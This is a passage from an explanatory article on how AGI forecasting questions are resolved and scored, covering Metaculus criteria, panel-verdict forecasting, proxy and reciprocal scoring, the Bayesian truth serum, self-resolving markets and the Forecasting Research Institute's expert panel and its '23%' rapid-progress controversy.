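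A single system has to pass all four tests in its column. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, considered three of the "weakly general" tests met by February 2026, leaving only the Atari game. He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test. Those are three different models, but a newer model can presumably do everything they could.

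Some of the tests may never take place as described, even if AI could pass them. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, and Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as "ambiguous". Companies have little reason to have their best model play a 1984 video game under these conditions, or build a model car. The SAT test also requires that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Training data drawn from much of the web almost certainly includes more, so a system could do far harder mathematics and still fail this condition.

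The rules offer a way around this. A credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria is enough, and the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can settle a dispute by majority vote. But somebody still has to make the statement or call the vote. Suppose a system already meets all the criteria, and each year there is a 30% chance that somebody establishes this. The chance that the question resolves within two years is then 1 − 0.7², or 51%, so the median forecast should be about two years away even though the capability already exists.

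This may be why Metaculus's forecast date for weakly general AI has sometimes moved later while AI improved. The date was February 2027 in mid-2025 and June 2028 about a year later, before it moved earlier again to September 2027. A forecaster who reads the date as a prediction of what AI can do would have mistaken the delay for a sign of slower AI progress.

### Precise and broad criteria

A question with a precise criterion can be settled, but the criterion may miss what people care about. A very small market on the prediction site Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that whatever system meets the "general" criteria will not deserve to be called AGI. The IQ item of 1964 had the same problem. The criteria can also be too strict, since an AI that did most office work but could not control a robot would not meet them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022),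 in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the available proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive".

Broad criteria keep the forecast's meaning but are difficult to judge. Nobody can check "every task", so a panel would have to decide which tasks to examine and whether one obscure exception means the criterion isn't met. If researchers already interpret "all occupations" in several ways, the judges probably will too.

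The Forecasting Research Institute tried a compromise in its survey of April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A majority of the institute's own panel then decides whether AGI exists. The panel would still have to estimate the percentages, because they can't be measured across every occupation, but it would not have to debate whether AGI must do physical work or how cheap it must be.

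The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. An ordinary median also accounts for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen, so it falls where the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The experts' conditional probability was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts the overall median at roughly 2057. That is 27 years later than the Metaculus date for general AI, even though the Metaculus question requires a robot and the institute's does not. Different people answered the two questions, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the criterion.

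Longer definitions also take more of respondents' time and attention. Murphy defended the institute's three-scenario question of 2025 by arguing that a more complete set of scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse.

For an event a year or two away, a list of tests is usually the better choice, because the tests are unlikely to become obsolete before the deadline. A broad criterion and a panel seem safer for an event several decades away, given how badly the 2020 lists have aged in six years. A project could also ask both questions, plus a third about how likely a panel is to agree that AGI exists if a system passes the tests. The forecast date for the tests is a reasonable substitute for the date of AGI if forecasters put that probability at 90%, but not if they put it at 25%.

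## What a forecaster should answer when a panel will decide

A forecaster whose score depends on a panel verdict does best to forecast the verdict. That takes an estimate of the panel's reliability as well as of the event's probability. Let p be the probability that the event happens, a the chance that the panel says yes if it happened, and b the chance that the panel says yes if it did not. A yes verdict can come about correctly, with probability pa, or by mistake, with probability (1 − p)b. The right forecast of the verdict is the sum:

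q = pa + (1 − p)b

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that AI can do most office work by 2035 at 25%. She expects the panel to say yes 95% of the time if AI can and 10% of the time if it can't. Her forecast that the panel will say yes should be 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.3125, or about 31%.

Under the Brier score, any answer x has an expected penalty of q(1 − q) + (x − q)², which is lowest when x equals q. If the forecaster ignores the panel and answers 25%, her expected penalty rises by only 0.0625², or about 0.004. Few people would notice a difference that small, so a reader can't assume that forecasters did this calculation just because it would lower their expected penalty.

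The best forecast of a verdict lies between b and a. With these figures, someone who is certain the event won't happen should answer 10%, and someone who is certain it will should answer 95%. The forecast of the verdict is higher than p when p is below two thirds and lower when p is above it.

### Forecasting a share of the votes

On some questions, forecasters predict what percentage of the panel will choose an answer. The best forecast then depends on the *scoring rule*, the formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. In a separate example, the event again has a 25% chance of happening, and the forecaster expects 90% of the panel to say yes if it happens and 20% if it doesn't.

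If the organisers penalise the square of the error, the best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by their probabilities: 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 20 = 37.5%. If they penalise the absolute error, the best answer is the median, which is 20%. An answer of 20% has an average error of 17.5 points, because it is right three times in four and 70 points off otherwise. An answer of 37.5% has an average error of 26.25 points.

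Absolute error also loses most of the information the organisers want. The best answer is 20% for any p below 50% and jumps to 90% above that, so forecasters who give the event a 5% chance and a 45% chance would both answer 20%. In practice, they would also be unsure about the two shares, which would make the jump less abrupt. Squared error avoids this problem, but its best answer is easy to misread. A forecaster who answers 37.5% neither expects a vote share close to that nor thinks the event has a 37.5% chance of happening.

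Even with the same panel, the best forecast can differ for the vote share and the majority verdict. Suppose 11 independent judges are each right 70% of the time. The expected share of yes votes is then 70% if the event happened and 30% if it didn't, while the majority is right 92% of the time. If the event has a 25% chance of happening, the best forecast is 40% for the yes share (under squared error) and 29% for a yes verdict.

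### Working back from the verdict to the event

Readers usually want p, and they can get it from q if they know how reliable the forecaster thinks the panel is:

p = (q − b) / (a − b)

In the first example this gives (0.3125 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.25, as it should. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an unreliable test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails if the test is as likely to be positive for people without the disease as for people with it, because the denominator is then zero. Similarly, if a equals b, the panel is equally likely to say yes whether or not the event happened, so a forecast of its verdict contains no information about the event.

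The estimate becomes unstable well before that point, because an error of one percentage point in q becomes an error of 1/(a − b) points in p. The error in p is 1.2 points for the panel in the example, but 10 points for a panel with a at 55% and b at 45%.

The problem is worst for rare events, because nearly all the yes verdicts come from the many cases in which the event didn't happen. In the table, a is 95% and b is 5%. The third column is pa/q, the formula that *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives for the chance that a positive test is correct. The last column is the estimate of a reader who thinks b is 4%.

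| Probability of the event (p) | Best forecast of the verdict (q) | Chance that a yes verdict is correct | Reader's estimate of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 16% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 14% | 68% | 11% |
| 25% | 27.5% | 86% | 25.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% | 50.5% |

Misjudging b by one percentage point can double the reader's estimate for the rarest event, but barely changes the others. A reader who thought b was 6% would get a negative probability for that event. This problem is serious for events that are both unlikely and hard to recognise, such as an AI system becoming conscious by 2030. It is smaller for disasters that everybody would notice, because b is then close to zero.

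A panel's error rates also depend on how hard the question is. *From Alarms to Probabilities* applies the same correction to people who reviewed recordings of industrial machinery for faults. The assumed false-alarm rate was 5–10% for recordings with clear sounds and 15–30% for a group with many hard cases. In a blind test of only hard cases, the rate was 58%. A resolution council would mostly get hard cases, since a public record can settle the easy ones, so estimating b from its record on easy questions would give too low a value.

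Forecasters rarely report a and b, and readers can't work them out from q alone. In a critique of a 2025 survey question, titotal points out that two people may both say there is a 50% chance of a panel choosing "rapid" progress, one because they think rapid progress is 50% likely and the panel is reliable, the other because they think the panel will answer at random. Asking separately for p and for the panel's likely answer if progress is rapid and if it isn't would distinguish these two views.

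The organisers can also put the correction into the score, so that forecasters can simply report p. Liu, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, do this with a formula that cancels the errors on average. Let S₁ be the ordinary penalty for a forecast if the event happened and S₀ the penalty if it didn't. The corrected penalties are:

- after a yes verdict, [(1 − b)S₁ − (1 − a)S₀] / (a − b)
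- after a no verdict, [aS₀ − bS₁] / (a − b)

For a forecast of 25%, the Brier penalty is 0.5625 if the event happened and 0.0625 if it didn't. With the panel from the first example, the corrected penalty is 0.592 if the panel says yes and 0.004 if it says no. When the event happened, the panel says yes 95% of the time, so the corrected penalty averages 0.5625. When it didn't happen, the average is 0.0625. The forecaster's average penalty is therefore the same as if the organisers knew the truth, and she has no reason to report anything but p.

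The correction makes scores noisier, because their variance grows with 1/(a − b)². It also requires knowing a and b. Liu and colleagues estimate error rates from the forecasters' own reports on many similar and independent questions. On 14 sets of real forecasts, their scores tracked true accuracy better than those of existing methods. But few questions resemble the question of when AGI will arrive, and their answers are not independent, since one advance in AI could settle several of them.

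Another practical difficulty is that panels take up experts' time. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that a scoring rule that rewards honesty still does so if each forecast has only some chance of being evaluated. An experiment described in *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* relied on this. Forecasters predicted how one researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, would rate a set of research claims, and she evaluated only a random sample of them. A resolution council could likewise judge a random sample from a long list of AI questions, although forecasters would still have to wait until the council met to get their scores.

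### Proxy scoring

Several methods score each forecast immediately against other people's answers instead of waiting for the event, and so deliberately reward metaprediction. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a platform on very long-range predictions, would use such scores as an "artificial anchor" when no objective truth is available. Members of a resolution panel can see what happened, but these scores are calculated before the event, so honest answers score well only if the other answers are good evidence about it.

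*Proxy scoring* compares a forecast with a stand-in for the outcome, such as the average of the group's forecasts. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which a forecaster who answers y scores 1 − (y − t)², where t is the proxy. She doesn't know t, so her best answer is the value she expects it to have on average. That value equals her own probability if she considers the proxy unbiased. A forecaster who believes 25% but expects a group average of 40% should answer 40%. If the organisers used absolute error instead, her own probability would be her best answer if it matched the median of her distribution for t.

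A plain average of forecasts is often biased toward caution, as Witkowski and colleagues show with a coin example. The coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely. Two people each flip it once in private, see heads, and put the chance of heads on the next flip at 68%. Together they have seen two heads, which justifies 76%. The proxy therefore moves the group's mean m away from 50%, to m²/(m² + (1 − m)²), which turns 68% into 82%. How large the adjustment should be depends on how much information the forecasters share. If both had watched the same flip, 68% would have been correct. People who forecast AI progress mostly read the same benchmark results, so a strong adjustment could easily overshoot, and forecasters who noticed this would have a reason to exaggerate.

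Witkowski and colleagues tested the method on a season of geopolitical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. They compared 210 pairs of forecasters. With 30 questions, proxy scores identified the better forecaster in a pair an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on the real outcomes. With up to four questions, proxy scores did slightly better than outcome-based scores, probably because luck strongly affects scores based on so few outcomes.

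These forecasters were competing to predict real events, so the test is about finding good forecasters and doesn't show whether people stay honest when they know they will be scored against the group. Lehmann cites a 2025 experiment that did test the incentive, on low-probability events. Proxy scoring produced significantly more accurate forecasts than no incentive, and did about as well as the Brier score. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) ranks five kinds of evidence about forecasting skill roughly by strength, and puts comparison with other people's forecasts second, behind measures that use real outcomes.

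### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose it in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions that nobody can settle in time, or ever. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, split them into separate teams, and pay each person more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median.

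Karger and colleagues illustrate the main risk with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who get a prize only if they all give the same number for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They might all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, only the third outcome is stable. This holds only if everyone who does the modelling expects the others to reach the same answer, which is a strong assumption for AGI given how much experts disagree about its date.

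In a more formal version of the model, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize. A forecaster's best answer is then a weighted average of her own estimate and the answer she expects from the other team. Karger and colleagues assume that everybody's information is unbiased, in which case the two numbers are the same and she reports her honest estimate. But if she thinks the other team's answer will be 20 points too low, and she cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, her best answer is 15 points below her own estimate. In this model, a larger prize makes her work harder, but it also makes her copy more of any bias she expects from the other team.

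Private information creates a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams only partly solve the problem, because whoever finds the article still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median. They also don't help with information that people can't share, such as the results of an AI company's unreleased model. To discourage laziness and collusion, Karger and colleagues suggest making contributions to team discussions visible, keeping membership anonymous and using more than two teams.

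An experiment in June 2021 tested the incentive on 1,284 people recruited online, who made ten forecasts for the end of that month on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The organisers told one group that the members whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes would win $100. A second group could win the same prize for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win it only by lottery. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

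| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored against real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People scored against superforecasters clearly beat the control group. Their central forecasts were as good as those of people scored against reality, but their forecasts across the whole range were slightly worse, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03).

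The result is encouraging, but the experiment did not test the hardest part of the method, in which two groups predict each other. As Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting superforecasters, whose own prize depended on real outcomes, so the superforecasters had a reason to study the world. If two teams forecast AI in 2100 by predicting each other, neither would have that reason unless its members cared about the truth anyway.

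A second study came closer to the real method. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of US deaths from COVID-19, both with no policy change and under 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams ranked the policies by lives saved in very similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Nobody can check those rankings directly, but the two forecasts with no policy change can be compared with later counts. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and about 379,000 people died. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and about 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The teams' agreement on the policies is therefore weak evidence that they were right.

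After the tournament, 19 of the forecasters answered an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and put the average difference at 15%. A difference that size may be tolerable for ranking policies, but these were volunteers with good reputations, working with people who expected them to be honest.

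### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum* in 2004 for questions on which no objective truth is available. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else's answers will be distributed. One part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the distribution. The other part is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares, so even an unpopular answer can score well if it is more common than people predicted.

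Experts can expect to score better by answering honestly because people who start with the same beliefs should treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about other people's. Suppose experts are judging whether a system counts as AGI, and they all agree beforehand that the share who will privately think it does is equally likely to be 60% or 20%. An expert who thinks it does should raise her probability for the 60% case from 50% to 75%, and so expect 50% of experts to agree with her. An expert who thinks it doesn't should expect only 33% to say yes. If everyone else answers honestly, the first expert's expected score for the second part is 0.11 if she says yes and −0.19 if she says no. The second expert's is 0.05 for no and −0.28 for yes.

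The method works only under strict conditions. The answers must be categories, such as yes and no, and the original version needs a large group. People must also start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, as the experts in the example did. Lehmann notes that this is easy to check with the method, but that no study has reported checking it. He adds that people in published data sets often start from very different beliefs. The other participants must also be honest, because everybody can earn as much or more by coordinating on a false answer.

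The formula is hard to explain, so Prelec suggested telling people only that honest answers would maximise their rewards. Most studies did this, so the evidence is mostly about the effect of that statement. Lehmann calls this approach the "intimidation method", and it works fairly well. In one study, people asked what share of their earnings they would hypothetically donate said 77%, while those who really had to give the money chose 44%. People told that honesty would maximise their rewards answered 47%. The results might have been the same without a truth serum behind the statement, and honest answers don't always maximise rewards.

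One experiment by Weaver and Prelec tested the scoring without any such statement. People saw their scores change as they said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. They claimed to recognise fewer of the invented names as the survey progressed. This is some evidence that the method itself works, but people already know whether they recognise a name, whereas a forecaster has to do research before she has an opinion worth reporting. In a study of American football results, even the participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable predicted slightly worse than media experts.

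### Self-resolving prediction markets

In an ordinary prediction market, traders make money by moving the price towards what later happens. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the market's own last forecast. The procedure has four steps:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own.
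2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. When it closes, the last few forecasters get a flat fee.
4. Everyone else gains or loses according to whether they moved the forecast closer to the final one or further from it.

If the final forecast is r, a forecaster who moves the market from x to y gets r ln(y/x) + (1 − r) ln((1 − y)/(1 − x)). For example, if she raises it from 30% to 40%, she gains 0.11 if the final forecast is 60% and loses 0.02 if it returns to 30%.

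A forecaster might be tempted to mislead the people who come after her, since the last person's forecast sets her pay. The flat fee limits this by ensuring that several more people, each with their own information, always come between her and the final forecast. Their information gradually outweighs her influence. Srinivasan and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far her expectation of the final forecast can differ from her own belief, and each additional forecaster lowers that limit. If every later forecaster has a clue that is right 80% of the time, 20 of them reduce the limit to about 1% of its original size. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, 20 forecasters reduce it to about two thirds of its original size, so the market would need many more.

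With enough later forecasters, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it. Colluding by all repeating the same forecast is unattractive, because nobody improves on anyone else and they all get nothing. Agreeing to swap yes and no would still be an equilibrium, though an implausible one.

The proof assumes that forecasters are fully rational, share the same starting beliefs, and have clues that are independent once the outcome is given. The last assumption is the least realistic for AI. If 20 successive forecasters all rely on the same published trend in AI capabilities, they add about as much information as one, and any error in the trend will remain at the end. The 2023 paper contains no experiment, and Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step.

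### Predicting the group instead of the world

The main objection to all these methods is that forecasters may give the answer they expect from the group. Lehmann illustrates this with a game that pays two players when they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should answer "lynx" if she doubts that her partner knows the species. Even if both players are competent and well-meaning, the organisers will learn only what everybody already knew.

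People do learn to game payment schemes that compare their reports with other people's. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, online workers saw private signals and were paid for their reports in this way. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while workers on a fixed wage were more honest. The experiment made coordination unusually easy, because workers played the same simple game many times and could see the payoffs. Honest answers also required no effort, which favoured the fixed wage. With a single question about AI in 2050, forecasters would have far fewer chances to learn to coordinate, though organisers would also have fewer chances to notice if they did.

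The usual reply is that people who want to match each other need a common target, and among skilled forecasters the obvious one is the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this with the idea of a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to give. For this to work, each forecaster only has to think that the group's median is a better guide to the truth than any other number available before the event.

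That seems right for questions on which skilled forecasters have a record of being right, and the 2021 experiment supports it. It is less convincing for AI, where experts and superforecasters have recently made errors in the same direction. On LiveCodeBench Pro, reciprocal scoring would have discouraged the most useful forecast. An expert who forecast the 33% that a model soon reached would have been penalized for being 19 points above the median, while one who copied the consensus would have had a perfect score.

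In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues accept that such scores are imperfect and would trust them only where they reduce noise or bias or help predict measurable events. They propose "shadowing", which pairs each long-range question with a second one about the other team's median forecast. A dissenter can then give 60% as their own forecast and 25% as their prediction of the median, without losing money on the second. The first answer still earns no immediate reward, so an honest one depends on forecasters caring about the truth or expecting somebody to check it one day. But a gap between the two answers would show the organisers where forecasters think the consensus is wrong.

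Lehmann judges the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend these methods for policy or business yet. A good next test would have two teams predict each other's forecasts on AI benchmarks that resolve within a year. Nobody would be paid based on real outcomes, and a few members would receive useful private information. If those members' forecasts moved towards the truth, coordination would seem a much smaller worry. If their forecasts stayed close to the other members', organisers should not rely on the method for forecasts about 2050.

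## A current survey that leaves the verdict to its own panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. Its members forecast AI progress and will later vote on whether some of those forecasts came true. They answer each survey alone and only once, so the panel is not a Delphi study. The main vote planned so far, in December 2030, also appears to have a single round.

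### Who sits on the panel

The institute wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. It listed about 4,000 candidates, including authors of highly cited papers, staff of leading AI companies and researchers at think tanks. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions.

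Each monthly survey has five or six questions and takes the median expert 44 minutes. Experts earn about $167 per survey, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. The institute has promised at least three years of surveys. From the second year, it plans to repeat earlier questions to see who has changed their mind.

The experts who joined differ somewhat from those the institute invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, compared with 14% of the people invited. 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute corrects for these differences by giving some people's forecasts more weight, which barely changes the results.

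Its plan for the 2030 vote doesn't mention weights, though they could change the result. Suppose 60% of the members with ties to effective altruism choose a scenario, and 30% of the others do. The scenario's share is 38% in a plain count, but 34% if the members with those ties are weighted to count for 14% of the panel. Someone forecasting the share needs to know which figure the institute will use.

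### What the members will decide

The institute resolves most questions from published data, such as company reports on how many ride-hailing trips driverless cars provide. If the data for the driverless-car question are unavailable, it will consult at least three experts from outside the panel. For some other quantities that nobody publishes, the panel members themselves will estimate the true value on the resolution date.

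Several questions are about the members' own opinions:

- What percentage of them will choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030?
- What percentage will say by then that each of seven shortcomings, such as hallucination or the lack of long-term memory, is a serious limitation of the best AI systems?
- What percentage will say that each of eight barriers, such as cost or regulation, significantly slowed the adoption of AI?
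- Will more than half of them agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when?

The institute does not plan to resolve its question about AI's overall impact on society by 2040, because it considers the matter inherently subjective. The choice between slow, moderate and rapid progress is about as subjective, but forecasters are predicting the panel's vote, so that question can be resolved by counting votes. Murphy and colleagues list this vote as "ground truth", the label they use for official statistics. That is correct for a question about the panel's opinion, but the vote is only evidence about AI's actual progress.

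The institute's staff also make some rulings themselves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. The ruling follows the question's wording, but a panel voting on the question's intent might have disagreed.

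### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenario question in the first survey was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of what AI could do in each scenario. The table gives some of these descriptions.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI can do about half of the jobs that take a skilled person eight hours | AI can do almost all jobs that take up to five days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
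| Novels | Drafts need heavy rewriting | Publishers could release them after normal editing | AI can write one worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
| Research | Breakthroughs come almost entirely from humans | Advances are fast, but they are improvements, not revolutions | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Household robots | They load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | They do it in any US home, as fast as most people | They do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

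A capability counts if some AI system has it, even if nobody uses it. The system must be about as reliable as a professional in 2025 and cost no more. In December 2030 the institute will ask panel members which scenario "best matches the level of AI capabilities progress to date". The forecasters predicted what percentage of members would choose each scenario. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

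The first version of the report by Murphy and colleagues presented the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. The institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, also presented it as a chance but left out "most closely".

### Whether the 23% was a probability

Yarrow Bouchard objected on the same forum in November 2025, four days after the report came out. One of her complaints was about the missing words. She argued that without them, a world somewhat closer to the rapid scenario than to the moderate one would count as rapid, even if AI could not write prizewinning novels. Connacher Murphy of the institute accepted this within days.

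Bouchard's larger complaint was that a predicted vote share is not a probability. One person may be 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and another 99% sure, yet both would answer 30%. She compares this to an election forecast, where predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

She also gives a volcano example. If forecasters predict what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted, the true share will be close to 0% or 100%. Bouchard reasons that someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should therefore answer 100%. That would be right if the institute penalised the absolute error, but it penalises the squared error, so the best answer is the expected share, 51%. The institute could therefore have read answers about a volcano as probabilities, but it can't do so for AI progress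 because the panel will almost certainly split.

Bouchard did not persuade the institute on this point, but titotal, a blogger who took up the argument, did. The institute had mixed up three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress? The main text of the report presented the result as an answer to this.
- How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? A footnote described the question this way.
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? This is what the survey asked.

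The chance that an outcome happens can differ a lot from the chance that the panel chooses it. In titotal's example, a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if it happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 36%.

Working backwards from the published 23% in the same way gives a wide range of probabilities for rapid progress. If a forecaster expects 80% of panel members to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 10% otherwise, a predicted share of 23% implies that they think rapid progress is 19% likely. If they expect 60% and 5%, the same share implies 33%.

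Some respondents probably did no such calculation. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted misreading the question. titotal doubts that Mathers was the only one, because respondents spent most of their effort comparing the scenarios and nothing at the end reminded them what to predict. The institute had already dropped a question about AI in schools because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

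### The institute's defence and the correction

The institute's main defence was that it could score the question. If people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, nobody will be able to say whose probability of rapid progress was accurate, but a vote share will still be a definite number to score forecasts against.

Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that the question separates one person's view from the group's. Suppose a stubborn member called Bob will say "rapid" whatever happens. Researchers learn nothing from his own opinion, but he may still predict his colleagues' votes well, and the institute can reward him for that. This is a good reason to ask about the vote, but not to ask only about that, because a predicted vote doesn't reveal the forecaster's own view.

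Karger also said that the error had little effect on the report, which had several pieces of evidence for each of its five main findings. titotal agrees that the error does not invalidate the rest of the report, but notes that only a handful of the 18 questions concerned AI progress in general, and that the announcement cited this one twice. People who want to know whether AI will transform the world soon are likely to quote it without reading the others.

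By early December the institute had corrected three passages. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This wording matches the question, but some respondents probably answered a different one. titotal suggests asking people separately for their own probabilities and for their predictions of the vote. The institute could score the predictions and use the probabilities to learn what people believe about AI.

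A later survey gives a rough idea of what the 2025 respondents had in mind. In February and March 2026, 231 of the panel's experts gave figures for the same three scenarios. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports medians of 24% for slow, 50% for moderate and 20% for rapid, and treats them as probabilities. These are close to the 2025 averages. If the later survey asked for probabilities directly, many people may have given their own probabilities in 2025 too, as Mathers did. But this compares medians with averages, and people had more than six months to change their minds.

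### Disagreement about the slow scenario

Bouchard's original objection was that the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. She put the chance of AI having all the capabilities it describes by the end of 2030 well below one in 1,000, and worried that calling them "slow" would push people's forecasts up. She cited as evidence a Metaculus forecast that a reliable household robot will not arrive until mid-2032. The comparison is loose because the Metaculus question has detailed requirements that the scenario lacks.

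Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, replied that most of the scenario seemed close to what AI could already do. Murphy said that some people thought the scenario had already happened. Murphy and colleagues describe the scenario as a plateau close to current levels.

The vote would still work if progress were low, since "slow" would be the best match. But the choice of slowest scenario could have affected the forecasts. The institute could test this by showing some people a version in which the slowest scenario is no progress at all. Murphy said the panel would include tests of how wording affects answers.

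These people's disagreement about the present is more worrying for the vote. They had all read the same description and lived with the same AI systems. In December 2030 the panel members will have to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress using similar descriptions. Some will know more than others about what AI can do, and they will weigh its strengths and weaknesses differently. If AI makes major scientific discoveries but household robots still need help with the dishwasher, one member may reasonably choose "rapid" and another "moderate".

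The panel's vote may also affect how other forecasts are scored. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for some forecasts conditional on slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. The median expert expected the FBI to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 after slow progress and $70 billion after rapid progress. To score these forecasts, the institute has to settle on one scenario, but the vote will split the panel's answers among three. If the institute picks the most popular scenario and the result is 45% moderate, 35% rapid and 20% slow, it can't score either forecast, even though more than a third of the panel thinks rapid progress happened.

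### A majority for AGI before 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question from April and May 2026 is also about the panel's opinion. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median year of 2050 if that happens. Superforecasters gave the same chance and a median year of 2047.

Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives the overall ones:

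| By the end of | Probability if a majority ever agrees | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

A person with these beliefs gives the panel a less than even chance of agreeing by 2050 and an even chance of agreeing by 2057, the year calculated earlier.

The table treats the medians as one person's forecast, which they may not be. Suppose three experts give chances of 60%, 80% and 95% that the panel will ever agree, and chances of 50%, 30% and 90% that, if it does, it will do so by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two numbers gives 30%, 24% and 86%, with a median of 30%. The table's calculation works if the experts most confident that the panel will agree also expect agreement soonest, which is probably roughly true.

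In its heading for this result, the institute reports "a median forecast that [AGI] will occur by 2050". The heading omits both the condition and the panel. About six months earlier, the institute had corrected a similar mistake in the scenario result.

The panel might take several years to agree that a system meets the definition of AGI, even if its eventual verdict is right. An expert who expects AGI in 2045 and five years of argument should therefore answer 2050. The 80% also reflects doubts about the panel. Someone who is 95% sure that AGI will exist before 2100, but gives only an 84% chance that the panel will then still exist and recognise it, should answer 80%.

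### Two definitions and an unclear electorate

The institute's summary of the survey defines AGI in two ways. The definition in the main text, described earlier, compares AI with a 90th-percentile professional and limits its cost. A footnote instead refers to the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost.

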